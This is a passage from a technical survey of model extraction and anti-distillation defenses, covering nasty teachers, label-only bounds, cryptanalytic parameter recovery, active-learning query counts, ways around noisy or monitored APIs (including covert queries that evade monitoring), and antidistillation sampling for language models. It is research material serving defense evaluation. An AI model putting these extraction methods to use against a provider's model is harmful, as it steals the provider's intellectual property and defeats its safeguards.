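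The inequality is of limited use against extraction because a reply from a ten-class model can contain up to $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits about the top class alone. Customers pay for those bits, and a label-only attack needs nothing else. Low mutual information also isn't the same as low student accuracy, because accuracy depends on how the student learns. *Model Privacy* (2025) studies this dependence in theory. It compares defenses against four kinds of learner, from nearest-neighbor methods to neural networks, and analyzes the worst case over attackers whose method the defender doesn't know.

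### The nasty teacher

In 2021, Ma, Chen and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Undistillable*. Instead of altering outputs one by one, they trained a classifier whose unaltered outputs would mislead students, and they called it a nasty teacher. They began with a normally trained classifier $g$ and then trained the nasty teacher $f$ to minimize

$$H(y,f(x))-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_T(x),\,g_T(x)\big)$$

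where $y$ is the true label, $\omega$ is a weight, and the subscript $T$ marks probabilities softened by a high temperature. The cross-entropy term keeps the right class on top. The other term rewards the nasty teacher for making its remaining probabilities as different as possible from a normal classifier's. For the BMW photograph it might return 0.69 for "BMW", 0.01 for "garbage truck" and 0.30 for "carrot".

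The nasty teacher was almost as accurate as a normal one, so customers who read only the top class would hardly notice the difference. But students trained on it in the standard way, by matching its softened probabilities alongside the true labels, ended up less accurate than students trained without a teacher, which is why the teacher was called "undistillable".

The evaluation varied the students' architecture but kept the standard distillation recipe, which relies on the very ratios that the nasty teacher falsifies.

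Later in 2021, *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (Kundu and colleagues) changed that procedure by adding an extra output layer partway through the student and letting only the layers before it imitate the teacher. This left the deeper layers much less exposed to the false ratios. The "skeptical" student recovered much of the lost accuracy. It also learned well from normal teachers, so an attacker could use it without knowing which kind of teacher was behind the API. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial and colleagues, 2022) changed the training signal taken from the nasty teacher's outputs and also recovered much of the lost accuracy. Neither attack needed the teacher's parameters or a normal version of the teacher.

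These results refute the claim that no student can learn well when trained with a nasty teacher, but they are weaker evidence of theft. An attacker who already has the true labels can restore a student's accuracy by giving the teacher's outputs less weight. Evidence that the nasty teacher leaks something valuable would require the recovered student to outperform one trained with the same recipe and labels but no teacher.

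## Why a defense that keeps the top answer has a limited effect

Many classifier defenses distort the probabilities but leave the top class unchanged, so customers who read only the top class lose nothing. An attacker can also read only the top class, which limits how much any such defense can protect the model.

### The bound and its proof

Let $f(x)$ be the teacher's clean list of probabilities for query $x$, and let $\tilde f(x)$ be the list the defended API returns. Suppose the top class is the same for every query the attacker sends:

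$$\arg\max_k \tilde f_k(x)=\arg\max_k f_k(x)=c(x)$$

Any label-only attack on the undefended teacher picks a first query $x_1$, receives $c(x_1)$, uses that label to pick $x_2$, and so on until it has made $Q$ queries, then trains a student. The attacker can run the same attack on the defended API by replacing each returned list with its top class, which the defense leaves unchanged. The first query is the same in both cases, so the first label is too. If the first $n$ labels are the same, the attack picks the same next query (given the same random numbers) and gets the same label. By induction, the attacker collects the same training data and trains the same student.

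Let $S_{\text{soft}}$ and $S_{\text{label}}$ be the best scores an attacker can reach with $Q$ queries to the undefended teacher, using soft and hard labels respectively, and let $S_{\text{def}}$ be the best score against the defended one. The argument shows that $S_{\text{def}}\ge S_{\text{label}}$, so

$$S_{\text{soft}}-S_{\text{def}}\;\le\;S_{\text{soft}}-S_{\text{label}}$$

The defense can remove at most the advantage of soft labels over hard ones. This limit holds even if the distortion is random, secret or different for each account, because the attacker doesn't need to know how it works.

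An API that returns only the top class already reaches this limit, because it leaves the attacker with only $S_{\text{label}}$. No distortion that keeps the top class can protect better against the best attacker than deleting the probabilities does. A more elaborate method is worth having only if customers can still use the distorted probabilities.

### An example with three classes

Suppose an attacker sends photographs of a BMW, a garbage truck and a carrot. For each photograph, the API returns a list that scores the right class only slightly above a wrong one. The numbers in the lists are invented, and each list gives the classes in the order BMW, garbage truck, carrot.

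| Photograph | Clean output | Returned output | After discarding the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.51, 0.00, 0.49) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Garbage truck | (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | (0.00, 0.51, 0.49) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Carrot | (0.01, 0.04, 0.95) | (0.49, 0.00, 0.51) | (0, 0, 1) |

A passive student learns from the first row that a BMW looks almost as much like a carrot as like a BMW. An attacker who keeps only the top class gets the last column, which is what an undefended label-only API would provide, but still doesn't learn that a BMW resembles a truck more than a carrot.

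The hard label is also closer to the clean output than the returned list is. For the BMW, the L1 distance from the clean output is 0.20 for the hard label and 0.94 for the returned list. In general, the hard label's distance is $2(1-y_{\max})$, where $y_{\max}$ is the teacher's highest probability. Discarding the probabilities therefore adds little error when $y_{\max}$ is close to 1 and more when it is lower.

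Orekondy and colleagues observed the effect of the bound when they tested the reverse sigmoid and MAD-argmax, a version of MAD that must keep the top class. Both defenses reduced a passive student's accuracy by at least 20% on all six datasets. But on CIFAR-10, attackers who trained on the top class alone recovered up to 100% of the original accuracy.

### How much the probabilities are worth

The bound is not very informative until someone measures the gap between soft and hard labels. The table compares the two without a defense. The first three rows show how many queries the attacker needed on average, and the others show the student's accuracy.

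| Teacher and attack | With probabilities | With labels only | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries | 2,050 queries | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries | 26,000 queries | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries | 108,200 queries | Tramèr and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 queries | 78.7% | 78.5% | Orekondy and colleagues |
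| CUB200 (birds), 50,000 queries | 65.1% | 41.7% | Orekondy and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, drawn shapes | 91.2% | 84.5% | Sanyal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated photographs | 94.0% | 92.1% | Sanyal and colleagues |

In their 2016 experiments, Tramèr and colleagues needed many more queries when the model returned labels without probabilities. For a two-class model, a probability gives the attacker an equation to solve, while a label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on. The attacker then has to search along a line for the place where the label flips, halving the remaining interval with each query, which helps explain the factor of 50. A different method repeatedly trained a copy and then queried the points where the copy was least certain. With an average of 827 queries, it produced copies that agreed with the teacher on over 99% of tested inputs.

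That method helped little on the small neural networks. Even with 20 times as many queries, the label-only copies agreed with the teacher on 99.2% of test inputs, compared with more than 99.9% for copies made with probabilities. But Amazon charged \$0.0001 per prediction at the time, so 108,200 queries would have cost only about \$11.

At a fixed budget of 50,000 queries, the probabilities helped the student much more on some tasks than on others. Orekondy and colleagues found that without them the student lost 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but 23.4 points on the 200 bird classes of CUB200. On datasets with many classes, replacing the probabilities with a hard label changed the output by an L1 distance of about 1, so by the formula above, the teacher's top probability averaged only about one half.

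Withholding probabilities can therefore provide real protection. On CUB200, MAD lowered the student's accuracy to 41.9% and the teacher's by two points. Returning only labels lowered the student's accuracy to 41.7% without changing the teacher's, but customers no longer received probabilities.

In the last two rows, the attacker has no pictures from the teacher's task. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) trained a generator, a network that produces pictures, to imitate either drawings of random shapes or photographs of unrelated things. The teacher labeled the generated pictures, and the student trained on those labels. The student's predictions then guided the generator toward pictures spread evenly over the ten classes.

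The soft-label students had 20 million queries and the label-only students had 8 million, so the larger budget may explain part of the gap, but in another test label-only accuracy leveled off within 8 million queries. Assuming the students started at the 10% accuracy of random guessing, the label-only attack kept 92% of the soft-label attack's accuracy gain with drawn shapes and 98% with unrelated photographs. For CUB200, where guessing gives 0.5%, it kept 64%. If these were the best possible attacks, no defense that keeps the top class could reduce the retained gain below these figures.

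In practice, experiments can only compare the best known attacks. A better label-only attack lowers the ceiling for every defense that keeps the top class, including defenses already in use, while a better soft-label attack would raise it. An earlier label-only method needed 4 billion queries to reach 50.2% on CIFAR-10, while Sanyal and colleagues reached 85.9% against a similar teacher with 8 million. In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) try to make each label more informative by generating images close to the boundaries between classes.

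### Recovering parameters from labels

An attacker can also use labels to recover a network's parameters. The attacks work on networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. The boundary between the labels "dog" and "car" is therefore flat within a region and bends where a unit switches on or off. An attacker can find a point where the label changes, follow the boundary to a bend, and repeat this many times. Several bends caused by the same unit determine its weights up to scale and sign. The attacker then works out the sign and moves on to the next layer.

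Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, applied this method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden units. The previous label-only attack had worked on only four units. But the classifier was just 52% accurate, and Carlini and colleagues took shortcuts that a real attacker could not. They assumed that all earlier layers were perfectly known and computed the slope of the boundary from the network itself instead of estimating it with queries. Their running time also left out sorting the bends by unit, which would have taken weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up this sorting by several orders of magnitude and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small image network.

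The attack's name refers to a claim that the resources it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this because some units in trained networks almost never switch off. The number of queries needed to observe such a unit switching can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and leaving the unit out makes the copy wrong. They propose recovering its effect from the next layer instead.

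In 2026, the same team carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. The attacker also knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input, and relied on the API computing with high precision.

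These attacks are far from threatening a large commercial classifier, but they suggest that, for this kind of network, an attacker with enough queries can find all the class boundaries from labels alone, and that probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries needed. That reduction may still be very large. A ten-class label carries at most 3.3 bits, so recovering 935,370 unpredictable parameters to 18 binary digits each from labels alone would take at least five million queries.

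But labels alone can't reveal the teacher's exact probabilities, no matter how many the attacker collects. Ito and colleagues point out that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, although it changes the probabilities. For example, a competitor might want to copy the risk estimates of a lender's model that classifies loan applicants as safe or risky. Hiding or distorting the probabilities could hinder that competitor even if the labels were enough to copy every classification.

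### When the premises fail

The proof requires the top class to stay the same on every query the attacker sends, which is a stricter condition than good average accuracy for customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi list the reverse sigmoid among defenses that preserve accuracy, but in Lee and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 test it slightly lowered the teacher's accuracy, so it must have changed the top class on some inputs.

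Suppose a defense changes the top class in 0.1% of replies, independently each time. The chance that 5,000 replies contain no changed label is $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%, so the exact proof almost never applies. But about five wrong labels among 5,000 will hardly affect most students, so the bound remains a good approximation. Its accuracy depends on the share of wrong labels among the attacker's queries. Under Adaptive Misinformation, the attacker can get many wrong labels while customers see almost no change, and the bound is then of little use for judging how well the defense works.

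MAD also changes some labels. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues tried several ways around it, including other student architectures, other training algorithms, and repeated queries with cropped or flipped images. Discarding the probabilities worked best, but the student was still nine points less accurate than without the defense. This extra protection is consistent with the bound, because customers who read only the top class also receive some wrong answers.

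The protection from wrong labels depends on their pattern. If a ten-class API changes 30% of its labels at random, 70% of similar pictures still get the right label, and each wrong class gets only about 3%. A student model with enough data can learn the right class from the majority. If the API instead gives the same wrong label to all pictures of one kind, the student has no correct majority to learn from.

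When the attacker can make only a limited number of queries, the bound still holds, but the defense can hinder the attack more. For a model of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries with probabilities and 65,000 with labels alone. If the provider allowed 1,000 queries per account, the attacker would need one account with probabilities but 65 without them. At an invented price of 10 cents per answer, the cost would rise from \$65 to \$6,500. Either change could make the attack unattractive, but the provider could get the same effect by deleting the probabilities.

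Suitable pictures can also be scarce. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher scored 78.5%, the label-only student of Sanyal and colleagues reached 72.8% when the generator learned from CIFAR-10 photographs but only 43.6% when it learned from drawn shapes. This 29-point difference is much larger than the two- to seven-point gaps between soft and hard labels on CIFAR-10, although the datasets differ. An attacker who lacks good pictures may gain more from finding better ones than from seeing the probabilities.

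### Sampled text and final answers

The same proof applies to a language model if the API distorts the log-probabilities but not the text. An attacker can ignore the log-probabilities and fine-tune on the text, so the defense can remove at most the advantage of having log-probabilities as well as text. This result has limited practical use because most attackers already train on text alone.

A sampled token also differs from a classifier's top class because it is a random draw, so many calls can reveal part of the soft label even though each call returns only a hard label. If a token has a 90% probability of coming first in the reply, an attacker who repeats the prompt 100 times and counts how often it does can estimate that probability with a standard error of about three percentage points. For later tokens, the attacker needs replies that begin the same way, which are much easier to get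 if the API allows prefilling.

Antidistillation sampling is outside this bound because it changes which tokens the teacher writes. A defense that alters the reasoning trace can still preserve the final answer, for example to a math problem. If it preserves every final answer, the same proof works with "final answer" in place of "top class". An attacker who deletes the traces has the same data as someone who collected only answers from the undefended teacher, so the defense can remove at most the advantage of traces over answers alone.

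The proof doesn't show that this advantage is small, and the results for image classifiers are only an analogy. The advantage may be most of what the attacker wants. In Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, fine-tuning on human-written solutions worked far better than fine-tuning on final answers alone. This suggests that a defense could keep every final answer and still remove most of the benefit of plain fine-tuning.

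An attacker can use the answers in a better way by letting the student search for its own reasoning. The student writes many solutions to each problem, the attacker keeps those that end in the teacher's answer, and the student trains on them. Reinforcement learning can use the teacher's answers in a similar way by rewarding solutions that match. If the student reaches the answer with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

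$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 96% for a problem the student solves 5% of the time, but only 3% for one it solves 0.05% of the time. The search therefore helps most with problems the student can already sometimes solve. It can also keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

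On GSM8K and MATH, an attacker can run this search with the public reference answers and no teacher, so a recovered student would be weak evidence of a leak, as with the nasty teacher. A fair test should use problems with no published answers, where the teacher's answers add more, or compare the student with one that searched using the reference answers. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation still helped students trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that searching did not fully replace the teacher's traces, at least for small students.

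Essays, programs and mathematical proofs have no short final answer that a defense could preserve while changing everything else. If the API returns the response unchanged, the attacker gets the full training example. If the API rewrites the response, the customer may find it just as useful, but the label-only bound no longer applies. Evaluators then have to train students on the rewritten responses to measure how much protection the rewriting provides.

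## What active learning theory says about the number of queries

An attacker can ignore distorted probabilities and train on labels alone, but might need more labels than anyone can afford. Active learning theorists study how many labels a learner needs when it can choose which inputs to have labeled. In the version closest to model extraction, the learner can make up any input, even one no customer would send, and ask for its label, which is called a membership query. A learning method's query complexity is the number of queries it needs to bring its error below a chosen level $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

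*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) observes that a prediction API answers membership queries. An attacker can therefore run any method that learns from membership queries against the API, and the method's query complexity is the number of calls the attack takes. The attacker must know the teacher's model family, such as decision trees, because each method works only for particular families.

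### Finding a threshold

Suppose a teacher takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if $x\ge w$ and 0 otherwise. If customers' inputs are spread evenly over the interval, a copy with threshold $\hat w$ gives the wrong answer on a fraction $|\hat w-w|$ of them. The attacker doesn't know $w$ and wants this error to be at most 0.001.

An attacker who can choose the inputs uses binary search. The first query is 0.5. If the answer is 0, the threshold $w$ is higher, so the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that contains $w$. After 10 queries the interval's length is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.00098, so any threshold inside it is accurate enough.

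An attacker who labels random inputs instead could use the smallest input labeled 1 as the threshold. The copy's error is above 0.001 only if none of the $n$ inputs fell in the stretch of length 0.001 just above $w$, which has probability

$$(1-0.001)^n\le e^{-0.001n}$$

This probability drops below 5% at $n=2{,}995$, so the attacker needs about 3,000 labels for 95% confidence. Placing the threshold midway between the highest input labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1 would reduce the number of labels needed to about 1,500.

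*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) uses the same example to show how the two methods scale. To reach error $\varepsilon$, the number of random labels needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, while binary search needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take about 30,000 random labels but only 14 chosen ones.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested active learning on linear classifiers, which classify an input $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs, 900 label-only queries recovered the direction of $w$ to within a distance of 0.0001. These queries cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time. Active learning also helped with kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries. On one dataset, the attack needed 48 queries, compared with 10,901 for the earlier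 method of Tramèr and colleagues. On the other three datasets, its copies were about three to four percentage points less accurate than the earlier method's, so part of the saving came from accepting a worse copy.

Some APIs return more than a label. Along with a refusal, a lender's API might return the smallest change that would have led to approval, called a counterfactual explanation. In the threshold example, a customer who sent 0.2 might learn that 0.731 was needed, which reveals the threshold in one query. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, proved limits on the number of queries needed to copy decision trees and combinations of trees exactly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Otto and colleagues proved similar upper limits for linear classifiers whose APIs return counterfactuals.

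### Random wrong answers

A defender might try to stop binary search by flipping some labels at random. Suppose the API flips each answer independently with probability $\rho=0.2$, even when an input is repeated. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the interval, and the chance that all 10 answers are right is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

The attacker can send each input $r$ times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that the majority is wrong:

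$$\Pr[\text{wrong majority}]\le e^{-2r(1/2-\rho)^2}$$

With 30 repeats, this is $e^{-5.4}$, or about 0.45%. Over 10 steps, the chance of at least one error is then at most 4.5%, so 300 queries find the threshold with at least 95% confidence. The inequality overestimates the chance of error, and an exact calculation shows that 15 repeats per step, or 150 queries in all, would be enough.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that repetition works for any membership-query method, as long as the API answers every input correctly more than half the time. If the method needs $q$ queries without noise, Hoeffding's inequality gives

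$$r=\frac{2}{(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

repeats of each. Their own formula has 8 in place of 2, which would mean about 118 repeats per step in the threshold example, but the conclusion is the same. The number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of $q$, so noise of this kind makes a long attack more expensive by a fairly modest factor.

Stronger noise forces the attacker to make more queries, but it also makes the service less accurate for customers. At a flip rate of 0.4, the threshold attack needs about 2,650 queries, and customers get a wrong answer 40% of the time. With ten classes, the attacker can identify the correct one by vote even if it appears only 40% of the time, as long as the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine.

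A learning method designed for noisy labels can need far fewer queries than repetition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried one on the classifier with 64 inputs. At a flip rate of 0.4, it needed 36,546 queries, or \$3.65, to reach the same accuracy as before. By the formula above, repeating each of the original 900 queries would have taken about 441,000 queries in total.

### Errors that depend on the input

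If the noise is fixed for each input, every repeat returns the same answer, so the attacker has to send near copies instead. In the threshold example, these could be 30 inputs between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and a majority vote works as before if the API decides each flip independently. The vote is unreliable only if the threshold lies among those 30 inputs, and then the attacker has almost found it. The attack still takes about 300 queries, but all of them are now distinct, so the attacker needs a larger data budget if the threat model limits it.

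Errors concentrated near a classifier's boundary are harder for an attacker to overcome. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a defense that answers each query with a new linear classifier, drawn from a collection of similar, accurate ones. Nearly all of these classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary, but they often disagree on inputs near it. Active learning methods mostly query inputs near the boundary because those are the most informative. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the API's answer was wrong about half the time on the inputs their noise-tolerant method chose, so a majority vote would not have helped.

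They broke the defense by giving up on clever queries. The attacker draws $m$ random points $x_i$ at distance 1 from the origin, gets a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1 for each, and adds them up:

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i$$

Points labeled −1 are subtracted from the sum, so most terms point toward the side that the classifier labels 1. The parts of the points that lie along the boundary cancel out on average, so the sum points in nearly the same direction as the classifier's $w$. At most 10,000 queries gave an error of about 0.1 in the recovered direction, and about 10 million gave an error of 0.001. At Amazon's price, the rough copy costs up to \$1 and the precise one about \$1,000.

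Evaluators shouldn't test only the attack that was most efficient before the defense was added, because this defense stopped the best active learning methods but failed against a much simpler one. The averaging attack never repeats a query, so it should also work when flips are fixed for each input but independent between inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues didn't test that case.

### Models that are hard to copy

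Some functions are hard to copy exactly even without a defense. Suppose a model takes a 128-bit input and answers 1 for a single secret input and 0 for all others. Each query rules out one candidate, so an exact copy takes about $2^{127}$ queries on average, far more than any attacker could make. But a copy that always answers 0 takes no queries and agrees with the model on every input except the secret one. A proof that exact copying takes many queries therefore doesn't show that an attacker needs many queries to make a copy that is usually right.

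Dasgupta gives an example where even approximate copying can take many queries. The inputs lie on a circle, and the model labels them positive or negative depending on which side of a straight line they fall. Suppose the negative side is an arc containing 0.1% of the inputs. There are 1,000 separate arcs of this size, and a positive answer in one of them doesn't help locate the negative one. The attacker has to query about 500 of them to have an even chance of finding it, so choosing the inputs is hardly better than sampling at random.

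The same family of models also contains easy targets. If the line cuts off a quarter of the circle, a few random queries will find a point on each side, and binary search can then locate the two points where the line crosses the circle. About 25 queries are enough for an error of 0.001. The number of queries depends on where the line is, so a lower bound for the whole family describes the targets that are hardest to extract.

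*The true sample complexity of active learning* disputes the pessimistic reading of such bounds by showing that active learning helps in the limit, often exponentially, in many cases where researchers believed it didn't. On the circle, finding an arc that contains 1% of the inputs takes about 100 random queries on average. Binary search can then locate the arc's ends as precisely as the attacker likes with only a few more queries. The attacker has to find the arc only once, so the initial search matters less as the attacker demands more accuracy.

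Some cryptographic functions resist even approximate copying. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to map inputs to outputs. By definition, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random function, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. An efficient attacker therefore can't predict its output on a new input noticeably better than by guessing, because an attacker who could do so could also distinguish it from a random function.

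The obstacle here is computation rather than the number of queries. If the key has 128 bits and each answer is one bit, 200 answers will almost certainly be consistent with only one key, but finding it by trial would mean testing up to $2^{128}$ keys. In a theory that measures difficulty only by the number of queries, this function would be easy to copy. The example is also very different from useful classifiers, which give similar answers to similar inputs. That regularity makes them useful to customers and also helps a student learn from them.

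### Queries that look harmless

Some providers try to detect extraction by watching for suspicious queries. Binary search would be easy to spot, since its inputs close in on one point. *Fraternal Twins*, a 2017 paper, describes such a defense for decision trees. The defense tracks what share of a user's queries falls close to the tree's boundaries, where an extraction attack does most of its searching. An attacker can lower this share by mixing in cover queries far from the boundaries. *Fraternal Twins* reports a test with 40 cover queries for every real one and concludes that the defense still reduced the risk effectively. Even if such an attack succeeds, it takes 41 times as many queries as the same attack without cover queries.

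Attackers may be able to do better by disguising the useful queries themselves. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies a learner whose queries and answers are all visible to an observer. A learning method is covert if an observer using any efficient algorithm learns no more from watching than from a set of random labeled examples. Covertness is useful only if random examples are not enough to learn the function. It would be pointless for the threshold teacher, because anyone with about 3,000 random examples can find the threshold.

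Their main example is a noisy parity function. The secret is a string of $n$ bits that marks some positions of the input. The function answers 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in the marked positions and 0 otherwise, but it gives the wrong answer with probability $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 positions, that is 1% of the time. Someone who can choose the inputs can send an input with a 1 in only one position to learn whether that position is marked. Repeating this seven times for each position and taking the majority answer would almost surely recover the whole secret with 70,000 queries.

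Someone who has only random examples gets one equation about the secret from each. Without noise, ordinary algebra would recover the secret from about 10,000 equations. With noise, about 1% of the equations are wrong and nobody knows which, so the chance that all 10,000 are correct is about 2 in $10^{44}$. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method solves this problem, a belief called the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption.

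Inputs with a single 1 would immediately reveal the attacker. Canetti and Karchmer showed that, if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, a learner can construct queries that an efficient observer cannot tell from random ones. Only the learner knows the hidden choices used to construct the queries, so the observer can't use the answers to find the secret as the learner can. Canetti and Karchmer also built covert methods for learning decision trees, which are thought to be hard to learn from random examples alone.

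*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) applies active learning theory to providers that monitor queries. A monitoring defense is complete if it lets honest customers use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy it. Karchmer proves that, under a strong form of the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient monitoring defense for decision trees of moderate size can be both complete and sound. A defense that admits customers whose queries look random must also admit an attacker whose queries look the same. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works or adapt to it.

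This proof is a serious objection to any claim that a provider can reliably detect extraction from the queries alone. It is weaker evidence about the monitoring companies do in practice, because their customers send ordinary pictures and questions, which may be harder to imitate than random strings of bits. Providers can also check payment details and links between accounts. The proof doesn't cover defenses that change the answers, and an attack that is efficient in theory may still need more queries than a provider allows.

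### What carries over to neural networks

A learning method with a proven query bound is also an extraction attack with the same bound. If a provider's model belongs to the family that the method covers, and the API meets the method's conditions, the model is vulnerable at that number of queries, whatever other tests it has passed. The provider can object only that an attacker couldn't afford that many queries, and a better method may later lower the bound.

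A lower bound gives much less assurance that a deployed model is hard to copy. It usually means that every method needs many queries for at least one model in the family, as with the line that cuts off a tiny arc, and the deployed model may be easier to copy than that one. To certify the deployed model, a provider would have to prove that copying it to the accuracy the attacker wants is hard, even for an attacker who knows everything a real one might know. The results for linear classifiers and trees fall far short of proving this for a large neural network.

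The attack results also become less certain as models grow. Many active learning methods track which models are still consistent with the answers so far and choose a query that rules out many of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that this is very hard to analyze for deep networks. They also note that error in a linear classifier's recovered direction often has no direct relation to its error on real inputs. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* questions whether extraction takes as few queries as reported. Some papers claim to have extracted neural networks with one or two thousand queries, while active learning researchers report less impressive results in similar settings, which is surprising if the two problems are the same. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* attributes most of the reported success to the data the attackers already had.

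The same objection applies to a student that starts from a pretrained model, because it has already learned a lot before the first query. In the threshold example, suppose the attacker already knows that $w$ lies between 0.70 and 0.75. Binary search now takes 6 queries instead of 10, and random sampling within that range takes about 150 instead of 3,000. The prior knowledge helps random sampling much more than binary search, so choosing queries now reduces the number needed by a factor of 25 instead of 300. A student that already solves 40% of a benchmark's problems may likewise need far fewer answers than a bound for an untrained learner suggests, even if the attacker does not choose the prompts carefully. This reduction is hard to calculate in advance, because nobody can express what the student has already learned about arithmetic as a range of possible thresholds.

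Most of these results also count labels, and a label from a two-class model carries at most one bit, whereas a language model may answer a single prompt with a page of working. In the threshold example, the attacker learned more from one counterfactual explanation than from ten labels, and a reasoning trace may be similarly informative. So even if a task provably requires 10,000 labels, a student might be able to learn it from a few hundred traces.

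## How language-model anti-distillation defenses work and were first tested

A student model can learn far more from a reasoning trace than from a label, so most output-level defenses for language models change the trace and try to leave the final answer intact. Some change how the teacher model selects each token during generation, while others retrain the teacher or rewrite the finished trace.

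### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues first ask whether training on a single token would make a student better or worse at the task. They answer this for a proxy student with parameters $\theta_P$. They set aside 30% of the training problems, have the teacher write traces for them, and measure how badly the proxy predicts those traces, which is the loss $\ell(\theta_P)$.

Suppose the teacher has written the tokens $x_{1:t}$ and might write $x_{t+1}$ next. One small training step on that token, of size $\eta$, moves the proxy's parameters to

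$$\theta_P^+=\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)$$

and changes the loss by

$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\ell(\theta_P^+)-\ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse, which is what the defender wants. But calculating $\Delta$ this way would require a gradient and a full loss evaluation for every token in the vocabulary before the teacher could generate its next token.

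There is a shortcut for very small steps. As $\eta$ shrinks, $\Delta/\eta$ approaches the inner product of two gradients:

$$\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

An inner product is the same in either order. This one gives the effect of training on the token on the loss, but it also gives the effect of raising the loss on the token's probability. The second effect is easy to measure for all tokens at once. The defender computes $\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once and makes two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly toward a higher loss and the other toward a lower loss. The penalty for each token comes from comparing the two copies' log-probabilities:

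$$\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon\nabla\ell)-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P-\epsilon\nabla\ell)}{2\epsilon}$$

A token gets a high $\hat\Delta$ if it is more likely under the worsened copy than under the improved one, though the step-by-step algorithm from Savani and colleagues compares the worsened copy with the unchanged proxy. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01.

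The teacher, with parameters $\theta_T$ and temperature $\tau$, then draws its next token from

$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac1Z\exp\left(\frac1\tau\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda=0$, the teacher samples normally.

Suppose the teacher in the cookie problem has just worked out that there are 8 dozen cookies, and only three tokens can come next. The table uses invented probabilities and a temperature of 1.

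| Next token | Teacher | Worsened proxy | Improved proxy | $\hat\Delta$ | Released, $\lambda=0.05$ | Released, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Then" | 90% | 82% | 86% | −2.4 | 78% | 47% |
| "Wait" | 8% | 14% | 12% | 7.7 | 11% | 11% |
| "fiber" | 2% | 4% | 2% | 34.7 | 11% | 42% |

Doubling $\lambda$ nearly quadruples the chance of "fiber", because $\lambda$ is in the exponent. Real teachers are also sensitive to $\lambda$. When *Antidistillation is Cheap* applied the method to Google's Gemma 3 12B, raising $\lambda$ from 0.015 to 0.017 made the output degenerate noticeably.

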